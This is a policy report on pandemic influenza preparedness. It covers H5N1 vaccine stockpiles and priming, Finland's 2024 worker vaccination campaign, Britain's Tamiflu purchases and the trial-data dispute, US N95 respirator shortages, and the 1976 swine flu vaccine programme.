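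A government can reduce this risk by keeping the first injection in storage until a pandemic begins. *Heterologous prime-boost with A(H5N1) pandemic influenza vaccines* describes both priming high-risk people in advance and using the stockpile early in a pandemic, followed by a matched booster. The second option looks better for the general public, because a government can give the first injection during the months it takes to produce the matched vaccine. But this works only if the stored doses are ready to use, and people who are exposed to the virus in the first weeks gain little. Priming in advance makes more sense for poultry workers and laboratory staff, who may be exposed before anyone declares a pandemic.

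### Antibodies as a substitute for protection

None of these trials could measure whether the vaccine prevents illness, because the virus was not spreading among people. *Influenza A(H5N8) vaccine induces humoral and cell-mediated immunity* (Liedes, Reinholm and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of reported human cases worldwide in 2024 at 84, so even an enormous trial would probably have had no infections to compare.

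The antibody level is therefore a substitute measure, and its link to protection against H5N1 is uncertain. Liedes and colleagues note that nobody has established a protective level for one of the two common tests, because results vary with the virus and the method. They used both tests on blood from 30 previously unvaccinated people in Finland. After one injection, 47% passed one test and 73% passed the other; after two, 83% and 97% did. A difference of this size between two companies' trials could come entirely from differences between their laboratories. Comparisons within a trial, such as GSK's vaccine with and without adjuvant, are much more reliable.

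The trials could have underestimated or overestimated how well the vaccines would protect people. The FDA argued that people below the target antibody level might still have milder illness. But a virus that had adapted to people might differ from every strain in the laboratory.

Another weakness of the priming studies is that none assigned people to priming at random. Goji and colleagues compared their volunteers with people from a separate vaccination study. Finland's evidence comes from nine people who had received H5N1 vaccine at least once between 2009 and 2018. All nine passed both antibody tests after one injection in 2024, and their average antibody levels on one test were about five times those of unprimed people after two injections. But all nine were laboratory workers, five had received four or six earlier doses, and with so few people, the true share of primed people who would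 pass could be as low as 66%. Still, all the studies found a faster response in primed people, even with different vaccines and gaps of up to 15 years between priming and the later injection. These results make it likely that priming speeds up the antibody response, but not that it would have stopped a pandemic.

### The steps a government can buy early

Producing and delivering an H5N1 vaccine takes several steps, and a government can pay for some of them without paying for the rest. The first step is to make a seed virus, a safe version of the strain that grows well. Manufacturers traditionally grow the seed virus in hens' eggs, purify the antigen and store it in bulk, then fill vials when someone orders them.

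| Bought in advance | Work left when a pandemic starts | If the pandemic strain is different |
|---|---|---|
| Seed virus | Growing, purifying, filling, delivery and injections | Laboratories have to make a new seed |
| Year-round egg supply | The same | Still useful |
| Standby factory | The same, but with equipment and staff ready | Still useful |
| Bulk antigen | Filling, delivery and injections | May protect poorly, but could prime people |
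| Filled vials | Delivery and injections | The same as bulk, with an earlier expiry date |
| Injections for exposed workers | A matched booster | Immune memory may still help |

Eggs and factories are the most general of these purchases because they can be used against any flu strain. In 2007 the FDA acknowledged that American factories could not quickly make enough vaccine for the whole population, so storing more antigen could never have replaced standby capacity. Eggs depend on hens, which bird flu kills, but a factory that grows the virus in cells avoids this risk. Peterson, Van Twuijver and colleagues (2022) tested an adjuvanted H5N1 vaccine made this way in 3,196 adults, whose antibody levels rose after the first dose. The US government helped pay for such a factory at Holly Springs, North Carolina, which keeps its staff in practice by making seasonal vaccine in normal years.

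A government can also complete some of the regulatory work before a pandemic. In 2007 the European Union approved a "mock-up" vaccine from Novartis that the company would manufacture only once a pandemic emerged, according to CIDRAP's *China approves its first H5N1 vaccine* (2008). This shortens the lead time and leaves no stockpile to expire, but people still have to wait for the vaccine to be made.

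Sales of vaccine for stockpiles were substantial by then. CIDRAP reported in 2008 that GSK had sold £146 million ($284 million) of its H5N1 vaccine in 2007, to buyers including the United States, Switzerland and Finland, and had promised 50 million doses to the World Health Organization for an international stockpile. Governments also bought antiviral drugs against H5N1.

A stockpile has to be renewed because vials expire and the virus changes. Finland's small programme for laboratory workers and veterinarians gives an idea of how often buyers need a new product. It used a strain from Indonesia in 2009, one from Vietnam in 2011–12, one from Turkey in 2018 and one from Astrakhan in Russia in 2024. The 2018 vaccine was based on a virus from 2005, so a new product did not always contain a recent strain. Bulk antigen usually keeps longer than filled vials, which is the main reason to hold it,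 but it also goes out of date when the virus changes.

### Finland offers the vaccine to workers

From 2020 a new clade of H5N1 spread through wild birds and farm animals across much of the world, and in March 2024 American officials reported it in dairy cattle. That year the US government had manufacturers fill some of its stored bulk antigen into vials. In Europe, 15 countries jointly bought vaccine from Seqirus. The European Commission's press release of June 2024 describes a contract for up to 665,000 doses, intended for people such as poultry workers and veterinarians, with an option on 40 million more. At two doses each, the initial order would cover up to about 330,000 people and the option would cover another 20 million. The contract runs for four years, according to Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health.

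This is a clear example of staging, with a small order for the people most exposed and an option to buy much more. The announcement included no trigger for using the option, and the option is worth less if everyone wants to use it in the same month.

Finland was the first country to use the vaccine. In 2023 the virus reached 71 fur farms there, and the authorities had about 500,000 foxes, mink and other animals culled. No human infections were found. Vaccination began in June 2024, after the outbreak on the farms had died down. Finland had 20,000 doses, enough to give two each to the roughly 10,000 people at risk. PoultryMed's *Finland* (2024), a report on a trade website, said the doses would expire at the end of September, which left about three and a half months to give everyone both injections.

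By October 2025 only 8.6% of the target group had taken one dose and 7.5% had taken both. Härmä, Palsola and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the 2024 avian influenza vaccination campaign in Finland*, looked for reasons in 17 interviews with health officials, industry representatives and others. The campaign began in the summer holidays, when clinics were short of staff, and officials had no good list of seasonal and foreign workers. Farmers worried more about losing their animals than about catching the virus, and a vaccine for people would not prevent another cull (*Why Europe's First Avian Influenza Vaccination Campaign Stalled?*, PoultryMed's 2026 summary of the study). Many also distrusted the national authorities that had ordered the culling. No fur farmer agreed to an interview, so much of this evidence about farmers' views comes from other people.

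The expiry date probably made things worse, because officials could not wait for the holidays to end. About 1,600 doses had been given by October 2025, which implies that more than nine-tenths of the first batch went unused, unless someone extended its shelf life.

Low uptake also removes most of the benefit of priming. If a pandemic strain appeared and the roughly 860 people with at least one dose needed only a booster, Finland would need about 19,100 matched doses for the group instead of 20,000, a saving of 4%. The priming trials enrolled only volunteers who had agreed to an injection, so their results could not have been used to predict the low uptake.

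### The Moderna contract

Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA) could change the choice between buying early and waiting. The manufacturer makes genetic instructions that the body's cells use to produce the antigen, so it does not need to grow a virus. It can design the instructions within hours or days of learning the virus's genetic sequence. A government that trusted the method could rely less on stored antigen and more on standby manufacturing capacity.

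In July 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awarded Moderna $176 million to develop a bird flu vaccine, and in January 2025 it added $590 million. The contract covered late-stage development and a right to buy the vaccine, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov't Cancels $766-M Bird Flu Vaccine Contract with Moderna*. HHS cancelled the contract in May 2025, under a new administration.

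Moderna published early results on the day it announced the cancellation. Among about 300 healthy adults, 97.8% reached the target antibody level three weeks after their second dose. Axios' *HHS cancels Moderna's $590M bird flu vaccine award* (2025) described this as "98% immunity", which overstates the result, because the trial measured antibodies and nobody had been exposed to the virus.

Pharmacy Times' *HHS Cancels Millions in Pandemic Influenza mRNA Vaccine Development Grants* reported that HHS cited concerns about the safety and testing of mRNA technology. Doubts about testing are an odd reason to stop funding a late-stage trial, which would have produced the missing evidence. A better argument for cancelling is that the money might have bought a vaccine nobody ever needed, when the country already held conventional ones. But if those vaccines do not match the pandemic strain, replacing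 them takes months. The contract had given the government a claim on a faster alternative, which it gave up before it had the trial results it needed to decide whether to buy.

Development continued with much less money. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemics, promised up to $54.3 million for the late-stage trial (CEPI, 2025), about 7% of the cancelled amount, although the American contract also covered other work. In return, Moderna agreed that 20% of its production capacity for this vaccine would be reserved for poorer countries in a pandemic. The first volunteers received injections in April 2026, and Moderna (2026) expects about 4,000 adults to take part in the United States and Britain. This trial also measures safety and antibodies, not protection. It is large enough to detect side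 effects that affect about 1 person in 1,000, but not much rarer ones.

In August 2026 the FDA approved the first mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, also made by Moderna. Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna's potential blockbuster flu vax*, warns that public scepticism about mRNA could limit its use. Moderna plans to use data from that vaccine's trial to support its application for the bird flu vaccine, which was still in testing in late October, according to Carter (2026), in *Moderna advances bird flu trial*. Even if regulators approve the bird flu vaccine, faster production will shorten only part of the lead time. The two injections are given three weeks apart and antibodies take another three weeks to build up, so an unprimed person would reach the antibody level seen in the early trial about six weeks after the first injection.

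## Trials and audits of antiviral and mask stockpiles

Governments can stockpile an antiviral drug without guessing which strain will cause a pandemic, as they must for a pre-pandemic vaccine. Oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that flu viruses use to release new copies of themselves from infected cells. All influenza A and B viruses have some form of this enzyme (the "N" in H5N1), so governments worried about bird flu in 2005 could expect the drug to have some effect on a strain that did not exist yet. They could also order it at once, whereas a matched vaccine would arrive months into a pandemic.

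The drug had two drawbacks. Its capsules initially had a shelf life of five years, so a country that wanted permanent cover had to keep buying them. The evidence that they worked came from studies of seasonal flu, mostly in people well enough to stay at home.

### What Britain bought and threw away

In February 2005 the British health secretary agreed to stock enough Tamiflu for a quarter of the population. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) that the Department of Health had prepared no business case because it considered the purchase urgent. The department relied on guidance from the World Health Organization, whose modelling of past pandemics suggested that 25% to 45% of people would be infected.

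A 2008 business case proposed raising cover to 80%, so that patients' families could take the drug as a precaution. Stocks briefly reached that level in 2009, when the department bought more during the swine flu pandemic. In 2011 the department settled on 50%. By March 2013 it had spent £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline.

| Tamiflu bought from 2006–07 to 2012–13 | Million units |
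|---|---|
| Total bought | just under 40 |
| Used, mostly in the 2009–10 pandemic | 2.4 |
| Written off because of poor storage records | 6.5 |
| Other write-offs | 3.5 |
| Left | about 27 |

The BBC's *Tamiflu drug bill 'shocking waste of taxpayers' money'* quoted the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, as saying there was "simply no excuse for this waste". That is a fair description of the loss of 6.5 million units of the drug. The committee's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) explains that Tamiflu had to stay below 25°C. During the pandemic, the Department of Health sent it to many places around the country, and when unused packs came back, nobody could show how warm they had been. The loss was £74 million, about a sixth of the money spent on Tamiflu. That figure slightly overstates the harm, because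 the packs would have expired within a few years anyway and the public lost only their remaining shelf life.

Most of the other write-offs were probably a normal cost of insurance rather than waste. Pandemics are usually decades apart but capsules last only years, so most stockpiled capsules will expire unused even if the stockpile is well managed.

The yearly cost of the stockpile depends on how long the drug lasts. Replacing £424 million of Tamiflu every five years costs about £85 million a year. Newer British stock had a shelf life of seven years, which lowers the cost to £61 million, and later stock lasted ten, which lowers it to £42 million. Extending the shelf life of existing stock therefore saves a lot of money for the price of some laboratory tests. The United States has tested ageing drugs in government stockpiles since the 1980s and extends the expiry dates of batches that pass.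 This works only for stock with a known storage history, so the missing temperature records would also have ruled out an extension.

Hospitals often avoid waste by using their oldest stock first and replacing it. That could not have worked for Britain's Tamiflu stockpile, because doctors had hardly used the drug for seasonal flu. Their prescriptions had cost £2.7 million since 2002, less than 1% of what the government spent on the stockpile.

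The National Audit Office also found that many patients in 2009 had probably received the drug too late to benefit. Regulators recommend starting treatment within 48 hours of the first symptoms. The department had set up a telephone and internet service to speed up access, but stockpiled drugs still take time to reach patients.

### The dispute over Roche's trial reports

Nearly everyone agreed that Tamiflu shortened the flu, but not on whether it kept people out of hospital or saved lives, which was the main reason to stockpile it. In 2003 a Roche-sponsored study pooled ten trials, eight of them unpublished, and concluded that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions. The FDA had seen a similar analysis and rejected the claim about complications because the result was not statistically significant. The European regulator accepted part of the claim.

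The Cochrane Collaboration, a non-profit that reviews medical evidence, had judged the drug effective in 2006. While its reviewers were updating this work in 2009, someone questioned their use of the Roche-sponsored analysis because outsiders could not check most of its trials. The reviewers asked Roche for the full clinical study reports, the long documents that companies prepare for regulators. Getting them took about four years, according to *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza*, the team's later account.

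*Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014) reports the results of 20 trials that compared the drug with a placebo. The reviewers obtained reports on 83 trials and checked 23 for completeness and reliability before analysing these 20, which had 9,623 participants, according to *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, an article in Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors.

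| Outcome | Effect of oseltamivir |
|---|---|
| Time until adults began to feel better | 16.8 hours shorter |
| Hospital admissions among adults | no detectable difference |
| Pneumonia in adults, without laboratory confirmation | 1 case fewer per 100 people treated |
| Vomiting in adults | 1 extra case per 22 people treated |
| Flu symptoms in people taking it as a precaution | 55% fewer cases |
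| Passing the virus to others | no evidence of a reduction |

The evidence for a benefit against pneumonia is weak. None of the reports included laboratory or other diagnostic confirmation, and the benefit was not statistically significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia.

Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and said its conclusions could harm public health. Roche had a good point about severe illness, because the trials were far too small to measure an effect on deaths. If 1 in 1,000 outpatients with flu died and a drug prevented a fifth of those deaths, a trial with 5,000 people in each group would have, on average, five deaths on placebo and four on the drug. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. The reviewers blamed the lack of evidence on the rarity of complications and poor study design.

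A later analysis of patient-level trial data did find fewer hospital admissions, but only among people with confirmed flu. The Cochrane team had counted everyone who took the drug, because doctors usually cannot wait for a test result before prescribing. They also suspected that oseltamivir affects the antibodies researchers use to confirm an infection, so the patients classed as infected might not be comparable between the two groups. Counting everyone is the safer choice for an ordinary winter, when many people with a fever have some other virus. In a pandemic, a larger share of them would have flu, so the benefit per patient could be higher than the Cochrane estimates.

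### Hospital patients in 2009–10

The swine flu pandemic provided the first large body of evidence on antivirals and deaths. Muthuri, Venkatesan and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors in reducing mortality in hospitalised influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 patients*, pooled the records of 29,234 patients from 78 studies worldwide. About one in ten had died. Because doctors had chosen whom to treat and may have favoured the sickest patients, the researchers adjusted for each patient's likelihood of receiving treatment, which they estimated from age, other illnesses and severity.

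Patients who received oseltamivir or a similar drug at any time had 19% lower odds of dying than those who did not. Those who started within two days of falling ill had half the odds of untreated patients and about half the odds of those who started later, which suggests that late treatment had little or no effect. The researchers found no significant benefit in children.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The team contacted 401 hospitals and research centres, and only 32% replied. Centres with favourable results may have been more willing to share them. Roche paid for the study, although it had no access to the data and no say in the analysis.

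A useless drug can also appear to save lives because patients have to survive long enough to receive it. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 10 of 100 patients die on their first day in hospital, before anyone can treat them. Doctors then give the drug to 45 of the 90 survivors, and four people in each half die later. The death rate is 4 out of 45 among treated patients, or 9%, and 14 out of 55 among untreated ones, or 25%, because all the early deaths count as untreated. Muthuri and colleagues corrected for this when they studied the effect of delay, but not in the comparison that gave the 19% figure.

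Wolkewitz and Schumacher (2016), in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A*, reanalysed data on 1,391 British patients with methods that avoid this bias. They found no effect on the death rate, although treated patients went home about three days sooner. However, their estimate was consistent with anything from a 36% reduction in the death rate to a 66% increase, so it does not rule out a benefit of the size Muthuri and colleagues reported.

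### The first randomised trial in intensive care

In 2017 the WHO downgraded oseltamivir on its list of essential medicines and restricted the listing to critically ill hospital patients (*WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir*), although no randomised trial had tested the drug in these patients. As late as March 2026, Sandercock (2026), who chairs the committee monitoring the British hospital trial RECOVERY, noted that a new review had found only 74 trial patients from whom to judge the drug's effect on deaths.

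REMAP-CAP, an international trial that tests several treatments at once, then compared oseltamivir with no antiviral in 442 people with flu who needed help with breathing or blood pressure. In the final results, reported in ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu "Pre-Release"* (2026), 19.8% of patients assigned to five days of the drug died within 90 days, compared with 19.4% of those assigned to ten days and 13.7% of those assigned to none. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers put the probability that the drug increased deaths at about 98%. Burrell, Webb and Cheng, who are among the trial's investigators, report in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* that Australian intensive care units were advised to pause its use while the investigators finished the analysis.

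These percentages represent only about 17 deaths among untreated patients and 62 in the much larger treated group. A raw difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the case for harm depends heavily on the adjustments. The SGEM (2026), a podcast on emergency medicine, notes that patients given the drug were sicker to begin with, and that only 79 of the 139 hospitals were willing to leave anyone untreated. When the researchers compared only patients at hospitals that offered both choices, the apparent harm was much smaller and very uncertain. The podcast still recommends against routine use of the drug in these patients.

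The RECOVERY trial is still giving oseltamivir to critically ill patients. Its *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026) argues that after decades of wide use, a major unrecognised harm "is possible but would be very surprising". The trial's own comparison may help settle the question, though it had only 458 patients by May 2026.

The drug now looks very unlikely to benefit these patients much, whether or not it harms them. The British business case of 2008 assumed that antivirals would prevent 40% to 50% of deaths, and even the unadjusted REMAP-CAP figures are hard to reconcile with that. Half of the patients had been ill for five days or more, and the signs of harm were stronger among them than among those treated earlier. This fits the evidence from 2009–10, when only early treatment seemed to help. A stockpile is therefore likely to save more lives if people can get the drug at home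 on the first day of illness than if hospitals keep it for the sickest.

### Hospital admissions and a newer drug

Most recent studies of people treated at home report fewer hospital admissions, but few are randomised. *Association of antiviral use for influenza among non-severe cases with subsequent hospitalization*, published in April 2026, used the records of just over a million outpatients. Those who received an antiviral on the day of diagnosis were 18% less likely to be admitted to hospital than similar people who did not. Among people under 65 with no other risk factors, admissions to intensive care were 52% lower. This effect is suspiciously large for drugs that shorten the illness by about a day. People who get a prescription quickly may also look after themselves and have good access to doctors, and the study's researchers urge caution.

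Baloxavir reached the market in 2018. It blocks a different enzyme from oseltamivir and needs only one dose. MIMS's *Baloxavir shows promise in patients with nonsevere influenza* (2025) summarises a review of 73 randomised trials of flu antivirals, with 34,332 participants, which concluded that baloxavir may reduce hospital admissions. These trials are better evidence than comparisons of medical records, such as the one reported in EMJ's *Baloxavir Beats Oseltamivir in Reducing Flu Hospitalisations*. In that comparison, 0.6% of baloxavir patients had been hospitalised after one month, against 1.6% of oseltamivir patients. After six months, the figures were 0.8% and 5.3%. A single dose taken for flu is unlikely to keep people out of hospital half a year later, so the two groups probably differed in general health.

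Baloxavir also seems to make patients less infectious, which no trial had shown for oseltamivir. CENTERSTONE, a Roche-funded trial published in 2025, gave baloxavir or a placebo to more than 1,400 people with flu and tested the people they lived with. Within five days, patients on baloxavir had infected 9.5% of their household contacts, compared with 13.4% for patients on placebo, a 29% reduction. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers counted only contacts who developed symptoms. Slowing the spread of a pandemic could be worth more than shortening each patient's illness, because it also protects people who never take the drug. But a 29% reduction within households would not stop a fast-spreading strain, and the trial's patients started treatment within two days of falling ill.

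Hospital patients are a different matter. RECOVERY notes that a trial of baloxavir in 363 of them found no significant improvement in recovery time.

### Resistance

Flu viruses can become resistant to a drug well before it expires. In January 2006, American health officials told doctors to stop using amantadine, an older and cheaper flu drug, because about nine in ten samples of the main seasonal strain were resistant. A government that had stockpiled amantadine in 2005 to save money would soon have learned that the drug was unlikely to work against that strain.

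Seasonal H1N1 viruses then became resistant to oseltamivir. In the winter of 2007–08 about 12% of those tested in the United States were resistant, and a year later nearly all were. Heavy use did not seem to be the cause, since one of the first countries to find high levels of resistance was Norway, where doctors seldom prescribed the drug. A buyer therefore cannot prevent resistance just by leaving a stockpile unused. By luck, the swine flu virus that replaced the resistant strain in 2009 was nearly always sensitive to oseltamivir.

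In 2008–09, Britain insured against drug resistance by buying enough Relenza for 15% of the population. Relenza still worked against the resistant H1N1 viruses, but it is harder to use because patients have to inhale it, and the reserve was hardly needed. The purchase was still sensible given what officials knew in 2008, because resistance had just spread through a whole strain in about two winters, and ordering and delivering a replacement stockpile during a pandemic would have taken longer than that.

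Baloxavir could now serve as a second drug, because a virus resistant to one is not usually resistant to the other. But RECOVERY warns that resistance is more likely to develop during treatment with baloxavir than with the older drugs. CENTERSTONE found that resistance developed in about 7% of treated patients, but it found no resistant virus in their households.

### Whether the full trial data would have changed the purchase

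A careful buyer in 2005 could have known most of the weaknesses in the evidence. The FDA had already rejected the claim about complications, eight of the ten trials behind it were unpublished, and no trial had taken place during a pandemic or included severely ill patients. The buyer could not have known what the unpublished reports contained, or that half of Britain's eventual spending on its stockpile would be for coverage beyond the original target.

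*Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* (Watson, Chen and colleagues, 2017) can help show how much this ignorance mattered. The team calculated whether the £560 million Britain spent on both drugs was worth it, counting only deaths prevented among adults in hospital. Five reviewers judged how far bias had inflated the results from 2009–10, and on their advice the team lowered the estimated reduction in deaths from 17% to 11%. The model's average values can be multiplied step by step.

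| Quantity | Average value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the UK | 50.5 million | |
| Chance of a pandemic within ten years | 38.7% | |
| Share of adults who fall ill | 23.3% | 4.55 million expected cases |
| Share of the ill who die | 0.72% | 32,800 deaths |
| Share of deaths that occur in hospital | 91.9% | 30,100 deaths |
| Share of those deaths the drug prevents | 11% | 3,300 deaths prevented |
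| Healthy years gained per death prevented | 15.2 | 50,400 years |
| Value of a healthy year | £20,000 | £1,008 million |

Subtracting the £560 million cost leaves a gain of about £448 million. The full model, which allows each value to vary, gives an average gain of £444 million but a 77% chance that the purchase loses money. In about 61% of cases no pandemic arrives before the drugs expire, and in most of the other losing cases the pandemic is too mild or the drug too weak. The average is positive because a few severe pandemics would cause enormous losses that the drugs could reduce. Even when buying a stockpile is a good decision, it will most likely go unused.

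By the same arithmetic, the purchase breaks even if the drug prevents about 6% of hospital deaths and every patient receives it, or 12% if only half do. The business case had assumed 40% to 50%, based partly on an unpublished analysis of American insurance claims. Buying the drug could still be justified if the true effect were far below that assumption, but not if it were zero. The model leaves out side effects, distribution costs, and any benefit to children or people treated at home. Some of its authors had also worked on the study of 2009–10 that supplied the effectiveness figure. REMAP-CAP is a more serious problem for the model, because many of the deaths that the drug prevents in the model would otherwise occur in intensive care.

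Access to Roche's reports would probably not have stopped the first purchase. The reports contained good evidence on symptoms and side effects but could not show whether the drug saves lives, so the main uncertainty would have remained. The National Audit Office similarly judged that a stockpile was likely to be justified even on cautious assumptions. The reports could have made more difference in 2008, when the department wanted to raise cover from 25% to 80%. In its own modelling, moving from 25% to 50% added little as long as the people at highest risk were treated first. The auditors doubted that treating them first would be possible in practice, which is a reasonable argument for a larger stock but is unrelated to how well the drug works.

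A large trial in hospital patients would have been much more useful than the old reports. Suppose a buyer thinks the drug is equally likely to prevent 22% of hospital deaths or none. Buying without knowing which is true gains £448 million on average, as before. A buyer who knew would gain about £1,455 million if the drug worked and spend nothing if it did not, an average gain of £728 million. Knowing whether the drug works is therefore worth up to £280 million each time the stockpile comes up for renewal, far more than a trial is likely to cost.

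The government could have bought the first stockpile in 2005, started a trial in patients with seasonal flu that winter, and used the results to decide whether to replace the capsules when they expired. Staging the purchase this way would have let it reconsider every five to ten years. Instead, governments renewed their stocks for two decades before a randomised trial tested the drug in the patients most likely to die.

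A simpler reason to delay a renewal was that Tamiflu's patent would expire in 2016, after which cheaper copies were likely. Partly for this reason, the Public Accounts Committee asked the department in 2014 to review its plans before spending £49 million on replacements. Letting cover fall below 50% for two years would have been a small risk by the department's own figures, and unlike most deferrals, this one had a known end date.

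Many stockpiles are now close to expiry again. Gavish and Huppert (2026), in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, question whether Britain, Japan and the United States should renew them at the usual target of 25% of the population. They assumed that every patient would receive the drug and that it would prevent 30% to 60% of hospital admissions. Under these assumptions, hospitals could cope with a pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, but in one as severe as that of 1918, demand was still five to nine times their capacity. They suggest smaller, targeted reserves combined with care at home and temporary restrictions on contact. The finding is a good argument against relying on antivirals alone but a weaker one against stockpiling them, because a drug that cannot prevent hospitals from being overwhelmed might still save many of the people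 who fall ill.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The United States made the opposite mistake with respirators. An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95% of fine airborne particles. It works against almost any virus that spreads through the air, so it protects against more threats than a flu drug does. After 2005 the federal government used emergency money for pandemic flu to put about 100 million N95s in the Strategic National Stockpile, its central reserve of medical supplies. It sent out about 85 million during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them.

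In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the Department of Health and Human Services had about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks in its stockpile. Officials estimated that the country could need up to 3.5 billion respirators in a severe pandemic lasting a year. That month the department's inspector general surveyed 323 hospitals and found widespread shortages of protective equipment. One hospital had received respirators from a state reserve, but their elastic bands had rotted.

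The stockpile's respirators were not replaced mainly because of money. Congress had paid for the original ones with a one-off emergency fund, and the stockpile's regular budget also had to cover anthrax, smallpox and other threats. Its managers gave priority to drugs and vaccines that no one else would keep in stock, and expected hospitals to buy masks from ordinary suppliers. This was reasonable for a local emergency, but in the COVID-19 pandemic hospitals around the world wanted masks at the same time, and many of the factories were in China, where the outbreak began. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the stockpile still held less than the recommended quantity of many items.

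Replacing the 85 million respirators at the usual pre-2020 price of under a dollar each would have cost less than the Tamiflu that Britain lost through poor records, but it would not have prevented the shortage. At 3.5 billion respirators a year, the United States would use almost 10 million a day, so the 12 million in stock would last little more than a day and a fully replaced stockpile about ten days. Ten days' supply would have been useful for protecting hospital staff in the first cities affected, but the country also needed standby capacity to make more.

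Expired capsules are also easier to notice than a failure to reorder masks, because the department has to record them as a loss, which auditors and newspapers can find. Unordered masks appear in the accounts only as lower spending, so there is nothing to investigate until a pandemic arrives. A rule that any large release from the stockpile automatically starts a replacement order, with the money set aside in advance, would have helped.

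The United States rebuilt its supply after the worst of the shortage. By January 2022 the stockpile held about 750 million N95 respirators, and the government gave 400 million of them to the public. Respirators typically have a shelf life of about five years, so those bought in 2020 and 2021 expire in 2025 and 2026. Officials again have to decide whether to pay for replacements after an emergency has passed.

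## Inquiries into the 1976 and 2009 swine flu vaccine programmes

A government that wants a vaccine matched to a new flu strain has to order it soon after the strain appears, when it knows least about how dangerous the strain is. The United States ordered one in 1976 and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the expected pandemic never came. During the 2009 pandemic, most of the vaccine arrived after the peak. Official inquiries into both programmes recorded what officials knew at each step and which options they rejected.

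### Fort Dix and a single decision

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill, and one died after going on an overnight hike instead of to hospital. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in samples from four men, including the one who died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed what followed at the request of Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977.

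The virus had evidently passed from person to person. Blood tests suggested up to 500 recruits had caught it, although only 13 were known to have fallen ill. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against the new virus. But investigators found no other outbreak in the towns around the fort or anywhere else.

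The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Manufacturers had already made about 20 million doses of vaccine against Victoria, the strain expected the coming winter, and would need new supplies of eggs to make a swine flu vaccine. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that someone should plan how to give it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

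Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that described the situation as "go or no go". It combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and monitoring in one proposal to vaccinate 213 million people in three months for $134 million. Only the egg orders had a two-week deadline. Some White House staff considered ordering the vaccine first and deciding later how to use it, but the idea was not adopted. The deputy budget director told Neustadt and Fineberg that there was no time to create extra decisions for the president.

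Officials also described the danger in stronger terms as the warning moved up through government. Sencer's memorandum described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days after he finished it, Health Secretary David Mathews told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected. No one did, and he announced the programme that afternoon. One person present later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real.

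### Forty million injections and a halt

Vaccination was due to begin in summer but started on 1 October 1976. The first trials had not settled the dose for children, and insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers until Congress passed a law on liability.

On 11 October three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC replied that among 100,000 people in their early seventies, 10 to 12 die every day anyway. In a programme that vaccinates millions of old people, some will therefore die soon after their injections by coincidence. Officials had foreseen such deaths but had not warned the public, because they feared a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

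The 1976 vaccine had a side effect, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. A doctor in Minnesota reported a case in late November, and reports from Alabama and New Jersey soon followed. The CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found signs that vaccinated people were at higher risk. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. While the programme ran, only one person caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs.

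By January 1977 the CDC's data suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome 11 times as likely. The risk was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that is about 380 cases and 20 deaths. In a 2003 review, the Institute of Medicine concluded that the vaccine probably caused the extra cases.

The suspension also applied to the vaccine against Victoria flu, because manufacturers had mixed it with the swine flu vaccine in the same doses. Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home at the end of January, and Califano released the combined vaccine for people at high risk.

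### Separating manufacture from use

Neustadt and Fineberg's main lesson is that the government should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they accept that the order for eggs could not wait, but argue that the decision to vaccinate could have waited until summer or later. By combining the decisions, Sencer left everyone two weeks to think about both. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred the government to make the vaccine, plan its use, and begin injections only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

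Sencer's staff had considered storing the vaccine and rejected the idea. An injection takes about two weeks to protect someone, while infection causes illness within days, so flu could spread through a city before a vaccination campaign there had any effect. Air passengers would carry it to other cities in the meantime. Vaccine had reached Americans too late in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and this time officials had an early warning. They also imagined having to explain, after many deaths, why they had left a finished vaccine in storage.

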